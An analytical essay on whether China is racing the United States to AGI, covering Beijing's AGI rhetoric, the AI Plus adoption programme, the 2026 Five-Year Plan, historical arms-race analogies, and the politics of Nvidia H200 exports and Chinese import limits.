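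Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further and treats AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Some of its evidence is solid. In 2020, the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute, BIGAI, to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023, the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and the national plan used very similar wording three years later. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China must "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, which does sound like a call for primacy.

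Other parts of the argument treat texts about something else as if they were about AGI. The Jamestown Foundation counts the government's August 2025 programme for spreading AI as an AGI policy because the programme promotes agents and foundation models. It also cites a chief executive's remarks as evidence of what the Party thinks. Xi's remark about winning the advantage referred to AI in general.

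The evidence about companies is stronger. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says "Our destination is AGI", and Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed the same commitment. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. He has also made a commercial case that AI able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up about half of world output. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has spoken of an "aim to lead the world".

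DeepSeek's ambitions matter more now that the company is partly state-owned. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. But Chinese labs generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", which is closer to the labour market effects Wu describes than to the overnight defeat Bessent describes. DeepSeek also intends to keep publishing its weights, which a company trying to keep a lead to itself would be unlikely to do.

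This evidence shows that the Chinese state pays for AGI research and that some of the country's best labs badly want AGI, but not that the state wants to get there before the United States. A government could fund four routes to AGI because it wants economic growth or doesn't want to depend on someone else's AGI.

### One set of documents, two readings

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. They disagreed about almost all of the evidence they both considered.

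| Evidence | The Believer | The Skeptic | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) | China's leaders want AGI | The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and *People's Daily* soon explained it that way | The 2026 Five-Year Plan uses the phrase again, separately from general-purpose models |
| Xi and Premier Li Qiang met Liang | The state is behind DeepSeek | Leaders meet many firms, and hardware makers got the best seats | The state took a stake in DeepSeek |
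| Alibaba pledged $52 billion over three years | It is more than Alibaba spent in the previous decade | It is $17.5 billion a year, and Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024 | Four American firms announced $650 billion for 2026 |
| China had no clusters of 100,000 chips | It lacked the chips | It added over a million chips in 2024 but scattered them, because nobody believed in AGI enough to pool them | Chinese labs still have far less computing power |

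The $650 billion figure comes from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, mainly because it found no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon and no national effort to pool resources for it.

The Skeptic's point about translation has weakened. Qian argues that one could safely read the Chinese phrase as "general-purpose AI" in 2017, but that it must now mean something more because the 2026 plan treats it and general-purpose models as separate tracks. But in June 2026, three months after the plan came out, Lu (2026) wrote in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Lu Chuanying is a government-affiliated scholar in Shanghai who probably knew about the plan, but may read the phrase in its older sense. Qian's reading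 seems to fit the plan's wording better, but the phrase can't establish what the government wants when Chinese specialists themselves disagree about its meaning.

The argument over chips is the hardest to resolve because the Believer and the Skeptic can both explain the same clusters, the Believer by a constraint and the Skeptic by a belief. Neither explanation requires the Chinese government to have a different goal from the American government.

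Qian suggests that constraints have also shaped beliefs about AGI. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come slowly, from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. That theory is convenient for a country with many factories and few advanced chips, just as the theory of a software intelligence explosion is for a country with the opposite mix. Expecting slow progress also makes coming first seem less valuable, since a six-month lead would matter little if AGI required robots to gather experience for decades.

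### Signs of change since mid-2026

The belief that China wasn't interested in frontier AI weakened in the summer, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Zhipu released GLM 5.2. A reply in The Wire China called that belief a misconception that came from treating Beijing's interest in deployment as a lack of interest in AGI. The releases show ambition and skill at two companies, but they are little evidence of what the government wants.

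Companies have become more open about self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Companies may have been practicing it before they discussed it openly. In February 2026, MiniMax, a firm that its Chinese peers considered purely commercial, claimed that AI wrote 80% of its new code, according to Qian. A lab can automate its research just to save money and end up on the American path to AGI without announcing that goal.

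Official language has changed too, but mainly about danger. Rebecca Arcesati noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's July speech was the first in which he is known to have mentioned losing control of AI specifically. On 16 November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It did not include a call to slow down, and jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Eleven days later, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"), published on the journal's website, described AI as rapidly improving itself and insisted on human control, but did not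 mention AGI.

These texts suggest that at least some people near the top now take very powerful AI seriously as a near-term possibility. If Beijing had held back only because it thought AGI was far off, it should soon start moving its scarce chips into frontier training. There was no public sign of this by early December 2026, though a few weeks is far too soon to expect one. The evidence so far favours the view that the Chinese government, unlike the country's leading labs, wants AGI as one useful technology among several and does not put a high value on reaching it first.

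### Does racing make sense only if others race?

Washington may want to race for superintelligence even if Beijing isn't racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a version of the race argument in which the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. One of its assumptions is that some other actor is racing or is likely to, and they write that without it there is no urgent need to race. That is true of a government whose only motive is fear of a rival. But they also represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and restraint alone 0. A government with those payoffs races whatever its rival does, because it wants the advantage for itself, though it can move more slowly if no rival is racing.

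Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war and deliberate misuse as well as misaligned AI. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. It might take a lead of fifteen levels of capability rather than one, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion could create such a lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human stayed in control of the AI.

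Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because racing alone and joint restraint are now both worth 3. This is technically right, but racing still never does worse than restraint. Both are worth 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is worth 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A government with the slightest doubt that its rival would hold back would therefore still race. This changes only if joint restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do argue that cooperation brings substantial extra benefits, and adding even a small one turns the game into a stag hunt.

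They leave open whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than the rival's dominance. But they consider that case unrealistic, since no actor is certain to race and one country's choice affects the other's. If a country races because it wrongly believes its rival is racing, it can convince the rival that it must race too.

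There are also reasons to build AGI quickly that don't involve a foreign rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AGI could bring cures and economic growth sooner, and that safety researchers may need advanced models to study. American labs also compete with each other, and OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google if every Chinese lab closed. Proof that China isn't racing would therefore remove one important argument for speed in the United States, but American labs would probably keep moving fast.

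### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has raced against an imagined rival before. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible and hinting that Germany was already interested. The fear was reasonable because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission months earlier and Germany had some of the world's best physicists.

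In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker describes how the German army sponsored uranium research but concluded early in 1942 that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. The army gave up control of the project, and research continued on a laboratory scale. That same year, the United States began building its bomb on an industrial scale. The two governments acted differently because they held different beliefs about how soon a bomb could be built, not because German officials objected to having one.

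The Americans didn't learn how little the Germans had done until November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined out of fear of a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that there wasn't going to be one, but hardly anyone followed. By then, the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan and America's position after it. This is about as close as there is to a historical test of what a country does when its rival drops out of a race.

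The "missile gap" was a mistake about numbers. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in February 1960 American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in place by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was about four. Khrushchev had decided to build few of the clumsy first model and wait for a better one.

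The analysts worked out what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would want to produce it. The Believer makes the same assumption in arguing that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. Khrushchev's boasts made the analysts' error worse, which is a reason to be cautious about Chinese executives' claims to investors that they will reach superintelligence.

Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) describes how the supposed gap also helped Kennedy and other critics of President Eisenhower's limits on military spending. Desmond Ball found in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the Kennedy administration knew the gap did not exist but still chose to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, in large part because of bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. Within about a decade, the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than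 the United States, as Americans had imagined in 1960. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

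## Spreading AI through the economy

Adoption means the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, public services and households. A government that wants adoption cares about how many of its factories, hospitals and offices use AI, and how much they gain from it. Adoption is much less of a contest than primacy. If AI raised output by 10% in both the United States and China, both governments would have what they wanted, but only one country at a time can have the most capable model.

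Some rivalry remains. A Chinese carmaker that uses AI to cut costs may take sales from an American one, though American drivers would gain if tariffs were low enough for them to buy the cars. The two countries also compete to supply other countries with models, chips and technical standards, often at each other's expense.

### AI Plus

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), has told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy and society. Its August 2025 directive, known as AI Plus, covers six fields.

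| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, AI tools for research in quantum technology and 6G |
| Industry | AI in design, testing and production; farm robots and drones; AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars and home devices; apps for companionship |
| People's livelihoods | AI tutors, assisted diagnosis, elder care, AI in jobs that lack workers |
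| Governance | City management, disaster warnings, public security, control of the internet |
| Global cooperation | Open-source models, and help with computing power for developing countries |

China wants more than 70% of the relevant users to have "new generation" smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It aims to become an "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035. The United States Studies Centre points out that nobody has explained how officials will measure the percentages. The smart devices include AI-enabled phones, computers and cars, so China could get much of the way to 70% as people replace their old phones. In *China's New AI Plan*, Zhang (2025) calls the numbers more symbolic than rigorous, but expects ambitious officials to start programmes in response to them.

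The State Council's directive lists many policy measures but no budget. The Council wants the government to buy more AI, and it wants more "patient capital", money from investors who can wait years for a return. It plans national bases where firms can test applications, and rules that tolerate failed experiments. It also wants publicly funded projects to release copyrighted material for use as data, and students to be able to earn course credit for open-source work. The directive also covers chips, better models and technology for very large computing clusters, so the Council is pursuing more capable AI as well as wider adoption.

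Other parts of the government have filled in details. In January 2026, the industry ministry and eight other agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing. In CSET's translation, they want three to five general-purpose models in deep use in the sector. They also want 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* notes that the education plan of April 2026 includes using AI to decide where to build schools and for classroom surveillance.

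Zhang found that AI Plus mentions national security once and never mentions the military, while the American AI Action Plan mentions national security 24 times. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft AI Plus, said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". AI Plus shows a government preoccupied with problems at home, though a public document about the economy doesn't reveal what the Chinese army wants.

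### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 made AI Plus part of national planning up to 2030. Writing for DigiChina, Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Planners promise cheaper computing for small firms and more AI in factories, farms and government offices. They want to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". They promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters.

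The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, lists 20 headline indicators, and none measures AI adoption. The nearest is the share of core digital industries in national output, which planners want to raise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. They label that target "anticipatory", meaning that they expect it to be met but don't strictly require it, while the targets for grain, energy and carbon emissions are binding. The box that summarises AI Plus repeats the six fields but leaves out the 70% and 90% targets. Beijing is clearly serious about adoption, but it holds officials more strictly to targets such as grain production.

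### Adoption in American policy

The Trump administration wants AI adoption too. The first part of its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, reproduced by AGORA) opens by stating that America must have the world's most powerful AI systems and also lead in applying them. The plan says "the limited and slow adoption of AI" is holding back the technology's benefits, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare.

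The plan's remedies include test zones where companies can try AI tools under regulators' supervision, and national standards for AI in healthcare, energy and agriculture. Agencies would measure how much AI improves productivity at realistic tasks. Employers could pay for AI training tax-free, and workers who lost their jobs to AI would get help with retraining. Officials would also regularly compare how far American and rival security agencies have adopted AI. In June 2026, Trump told the American agencies to move faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

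Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that the American and Chinese governments have converged on adoption from different directions. The Biden administration had put more weight on frontier capabilities, while Beijing had spent several years tightening its control of technology firms. The two governments do seem to share the goal, but they pursue it with different effort and different tools. China's AI Plus plan is entirely about adoption and sets percentage targets with dates. The American plan covers adoption in part of one of its three pillars, sets no national targets, and relies mostly on removing obstacles.

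Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Governments write plans for what they think markets won't do unaided, and American companies have been buying AI tools without government quotas. A thin chapter on adoption may mean only that officials expect companies to adopt AI on their own.

### Why Beijing pushes harder

One reason is finance. A shareholder in a company that builds AGI could make a fortune, but a bank that lent the company money would get back only the loan plus interest. Share markets therefore suit risky projects with large potential payoffs, while bank loans suit purchases with a predictable return, such as factory equipment. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that investors in the United States have given OpenAI a very high valuation on limited revenue. China relies more on banks and the state. By the end of 2025, loans to its small and medium-sized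 technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, about $500 billion. Its national AI investment fund has 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and requires provinces to add their own money.

The contrast isn't absolute, since Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public and CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies on American exchanges. But the largest American firms plan to spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta announced $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, an average of roughly $160 billion each, and have since raised their plans. Alibaba's pledge works out at about $17 billion a year, and the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which created TikTok, was planning about $23 billion for 2026, so the two average about $20 billion. The $650 billion equals about 2% of American output, while the two Chinese firms' combined $40 billion equals about 0.2% of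 China's.

These figures all cover planned capital spending, but they are not perfectly comparable. Amazon's includes warehouses, Alibaba's is a three-year average, and building costs less in China. Chinese telecoms companies and provincial governments also pay for data centres. Adjusting for these differences could narrow the eightfold gap but is unlikely to close it. The spending also doesn't measure interest in developing frontier models separately from interest in adoption, because the same data centres train new models and run existing ones for customers.

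China and the United States also have different uses for AI. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of Chinese output and a tenth of American output. The United States can hope for large gains from software that works in offices and hospitals, whereas China has more to gain from AI that runs machines. Chinese planners intend to keep manufacturing's share of the economy at "an appropriate level", so they are unlikely to wait for the economy to shift toward services.

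China's planners admit to sluggish demand, an ageing population and heavy local government debts. Robots could replace some of the workers China is losing and help to look after the old. It is less clear that AI can fix weak demand, because the planners also describe supply as strong, and more efficient factories add to it. This may be why AI Plus has a field for consumer products.

AI could also make youth unemployment worse, and the State Council offers little specific protection for jobs. Zhang recalls that state-owned companies laid off 34 million workers between 1995 and 2001, in a restructuring that Beijing continued despite serious unrest. Zhang thinks Beijing might accept such losses again. The United States also needs growth from AI, but so far that growth has come mostly from building the technology. According to CSIS, American output excluding data-centre equipment and software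 grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

Finally, Chinese local officials have career reasons to promote AI, since they rise by producing visible results in the industries Beijing favours. American Affairs describes cities bidding against each other with vouchers that usually cover 30% to 60% of a firm's computing costs. A typical voucher is worth up to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays firms 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

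In Chongqing's AI Plus plan, officials promise to pass 70% adoption in 2026, a year before Beijing's deadline, and 80% in 2027. Xi has tried to restrain such enthusiasm. In July 2025 he complained about officials who all chose AI, computing power and electric vehicles: "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" A boom in local AI projects is therefore poor evidence of how much China's leaders want adoption, since some of the projects go against their wishes.

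### Two theories that half fit

Peter Hall and David Soskice offer a general account of such differences in *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). In a liberal market economy, such as the United States, firms deal with investors, workers and each other mainly through markets. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, firms rely more on long-term bank loans, industry associations and lasting ties with employees. Hall and Soskice expect radical innovation to come more easily to liberal economies, because money and workers can move quickly into new ventures. They expect coordinated economies to be better at steadily improving established products.

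An American bet on AGI and a German programme for smarter factories would fit Hall and Soskice's theory well. China's programme resembles the German one, but China is not a coordinated market economy in their sense. The Communist Party and the state do much of the coordinating that German employers and independent unions do for themselves, and Chinese firms often compete fiercely. CSIS reports that profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. The theory also has problems explaining the United States, where the government has taken a stake in Intel and decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad. Hall and Soskice focus on firms and don't account well enough for what both governments are doing.

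In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, across their whole economy, more than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power after spreading machine-based production across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which put computers to wider use. Ding considers the key institution to be an education system that trains many competent engineers, as well as a few brilliant ones.

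If Ding is right, a country could have the best AI model for years and still lose ground to one that used AI more widely. China's strategy seems to aim for this wider use, but Ding thinks the country has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. One sign of this is that about 28% of China's potential users have moved to cloud computing, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, according to Chinese state think tank figures cited by Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China for DigiChina. Ding would expect America's strength to come from adoption, but American politicians talk mostly about frontier AI.

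Ding's cases also involve technologies that took decades to spread and could not improve themselves. A company can start using a new AI model the day it comes out, and AI agents can do some of the work of fitting it into the business. If AI research becomes largely automatic, a lead at the frontier might turn into a wide economic lead much faster than a lead in electric motors did. Robots, power lines and hospital procedures would still take time to change, so the theory applies better to factories than to software.

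### Who is ahead in adoption?

CSIS doubts that China has an advantage in adoption at all. The surveys it compares point in different directions.

| Source and date | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% | 57% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | People using AI regularly for work | 25% | 15% |
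| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America. The surveys disagree partly because they ask different questions. A company can say that it uses AI when only a few of its employees do, and SAS found American organisations slightly ahead in full implementation. Microsoft estimates use partly from its own products' data, which is a poor source for a country where most people use Chinese apps. Even by Microsoft's estimate, China has about 2.6 times as many users as the United States, because its population is so much larger. All these surveys date from 2025 or earlier, and adoption was rising fast in both countries when they came out.

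China's clearest lead is in factory robots. It had about 2.03 million in operation in 2024, while the United States had about 394,000. But China also has around 100 million manufacturing workers, compared with about 13 million in the United States, so it has roughly 200 robots for every 10,000 workers, while the United States has roughly 300. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements without any AI, so their number is a better measure of automation than of the spread of AI.

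The two countries' adoption is also hard to separate. CSIS points out that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. This counts as American adoption, but a Chinese model makes it cheaper, so it is a small example of one country gaining from the other's success.

### What Beijing would do with more chips

Beijing may talk about adoption because the frontier is out of reach. Chinese companies can't get enough of the best chips, so it makes sense for them to build small models for particular jobs. Schaefer thinks American export controls pushed planners towards getting more out of existing hardware. Guizhou province, one of the country's main data-centre hubs, has about as much AI computing power as 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. American Affairs estimates that this is a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at a single site in Memphis.

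But China's interest in adoption is older than the chip shortage. In the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, Chinese officials already wanted AI in cars, factories and homes, seven years before Washington introduced broad chip controls. Adoption also needs chips. If hundreds of millions of people use AI agents every day, the chips running those agents can't be used to train new models. The shortage still favours adoption somewhat, because chips too weak to train a frontier model can often run a finished one. It has probably strengthened Beijing's preference for adoption, but the ageing population and weak economy would be reasons for it anyway.

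Alternatively, adoption may be a route to primacy. CSIS describes how early productivity gains could help pay for better models and more infrastructure. Planners write of securing "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects their "extraordinary measures" with a bid for global leadership. Xi spoke of winning the advantage in AI at a Politburo meeting in April 2025. Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that the meeting's official headline was about an "application-oriented approach", so Xi evidently saw no conflict between seeking the advantage and promoting applications.

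A government that followed Ding's theory might want to be the leading economic power without caring who had the best model. It would then have reason to dislike American adoption of AI as well as American breakthroughs. Beijing's support for open-source models is some evidence that it doesn't oppose American adoption, because American firms can use them too. But this evidence is weak, since Beijing could also be supporting them to win customers from American AI companies.

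Ample chips would help to distinguish these motives:

- **If Beijing values adoption for itself,** most of the extra chips that the state pays for would go to running models in factories, hospitals and offices, and to cheap computing for small firms.
- **If it has been settling for adoption,** it would start building the giant clusters it is now only studying, pool the chips for training, and let AI Plus slip down its list of priorities.
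- **If adoption is a route to primacy,** it would spend heavily on both and try to keep the gains at home, for example by limiting exports of its best robots and models.

DeepSeek and Moonshot would put more chips into training in all three cases, so the state's own spending would be better evidence of which case holds. That evidence could still be ambiguous. According to American Affairs, the central government has not settled on one approach to AI and is supporting several. With plenty of chips, it could expand all of them at once, and outsiders would have to judge its priorities from how it divided the increase.

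## Independence from foreign chips and models

Self-reliance in AI means being able to build and run it without chips, software or models that a rival can cut off. Self-reliance and primacy often require the same things, such as better chip factories, but they conflict when a rival offers to sell good chips. A government that cared most about being first soon would buy as many as it could get. One that cared more about independence might turn them down, because every purchase takes a sale from its own chipmakers and gives its engineers another reason to write software for foreign hardware.

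China has faced this choice since 2025 with two chips from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers prefer. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H200 can still train advanced models, though it is not Nvidia's newest chip. It scores six to seven times as high as the H20 on "total processing performance", the measure in the American rules.

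### From the H20 to the H200

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 too, which stopped sales, but it reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips for itself.

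Beijing responded coolly. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology firms to stop buying another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese AI chips.

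Trump then made a much better offer in December 2025, when he cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists conditions including third-party testing and safeguards against remote use by prohibited parties. The administration seemed keen to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export licences, pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

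But even when America licenses an export, the Chinese buyer needs China's permission to import the chips. In July, Kessler told Congress that the number of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. The numbers below come from PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

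| Stage | H200s and similar AMD chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked Washington for permission to sell | More than 3.4 million |
| Washington had approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing might let in, according to a July report (H200s only) | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Several big internet firms had each received by early November (H200s only) | About 10,000 |

The chips Washington approved have more than 18 times the computing power of all the AI chips in Guizhou province. Beijing was ready to accept less than a quarter of them.

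AsiaOne also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's permission to import them. That number comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In autumn 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or $35,000 to $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 70,000 chips, and even at half the price it would buy fewer than 140,000. If the stockpile is real, most of it probably reached Hong Kong through channels other than Nvidia's licensed sales.

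AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200, which he linked to China's efforts to develop its own chips. This may describe Beijing's position fairly, but it doesn't describe Chinese companies well. Nvidia and AMD would probably not have sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to customers who didn't want them.

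Chinese companies are even trying to buy worse chips in bulk. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is a workstation chip that Nvidia can legally sell in China. The orders probably overstate demand, because Nvidia had told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. But a year earlier, Chinese firms had shown little interest in a similar card because it cost too much for its performance, according to 권 (2026) in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* ("Chinese big tech wants 46 trillion won of chips; even Nvidia is struggling with the flood of orders"). Their shortage of computing power has since become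 much worse. They want the new cards mainly for inference, although officials had told them to prefer Chinese chips for that work.

### Why Beijing holds back

At least five explanations could account for the import limits, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Beijing keeps the limits even when chips are scarce and the supply looks steady |
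| Fear of tampering | Officials keep Nvidia chips away from the most sensitive work, and relax once Chinese engineers can inspect them |
| Protecting domestic chipmakers | Beijing is strictest where Chinese chips are good enough, and relents when local factories have sold out |
| Access by other routes | Beijing lets in more chips once Washington closes off rented and smuggled ones |
| Bargaining | Beijing lets chips in as part of a deal, for instance in return for better chips or chipmaking tools |

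The July guidance fits well with an aim of protecting domestic chipmakers. Officials wanted firms to use Chinese chips for inference, where those chips are most competitive, and allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are least competitive. But by the end of October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to face such prices if Chinese factories could meet demand, so the limits win those factories few extra sales now. The limits also keep future customers from settling on Nvidia's software, which matters more for building an independent industry over ten years than for helping chipmakers in 2026.

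Fear of tampering is harder to reconcile with the guidance. Officials let the H200 into the data centres where Alibaba and DeepSeek train their best models, and a back door would do some of its worst damage there. The fear may still be sincere. American legislators have proposed making exported chips report their location, and the H200s pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China.

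Beijing could also more easily refuse chips if its companies were using better ones elsewhere. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, lets Chinese firms use advanced chips remotely. Other Chinese firms buy smuggled machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled machines.

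Each firm's American licence covered up to about 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If Beijing set that condition, it makes more sense as a way to reserve the mainland market for Chinese chipmakers, while still letting the big labs train their models, than as protection against being cut off. Washington can more easily stop Chinese firms from using a chip in Malaysia than one in Shanghai.

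Chinese companies' access to overseas chips is vulnerable to US export controls. Under a Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or only about 760 H200s. The department also tightened licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it fears that buyers will pass chips on to China.

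Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If Beijing responds by letting in many more H200s, overseas access was probably the main reason it could refuse them before. If it doesn't, self-reliance becomes a more likely reason. But the chips may no longer be on offer. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why, so for now low imports are weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

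There is less evidence that Beijing is holding out for a better offer. It has been cool towards Nvidia since summer 2025, through several rounds of talks and a large improvement in what Washington was willing to sell, and it hasn't said what it wants in return for letting the chips in. It could still be bargaining. Chips and export controls were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the trade truce doesn't expire until 10 January 2027.

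Self-reliance, pursued partly by protecting Chinese chipmakers, fits the sequence best. This counts heavily against the idea that being first soon is Beijing's top priority, though Beijing may still want to be first eventually. A government that expects AGI in fifteen years could sensibly give up computing power now to build a chip industry that nobody can cut off later. The exception for training also suggests that Beijing doesn't want its labs to fall far behind in the meantime.

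### What Chinese labs gain by publishing their models

A shortage of computing power is one reason Chinese companies give their models away. When a firm in Brazil downloads Kimi, it supplies its own chips, so Moonshot gains a user without having to run the model. Customers who wouldn't send private data to a server in China can run the model on their own computers. Outside engineers can also find faults in the model and build tools that work with it, without Moonshot paying them.

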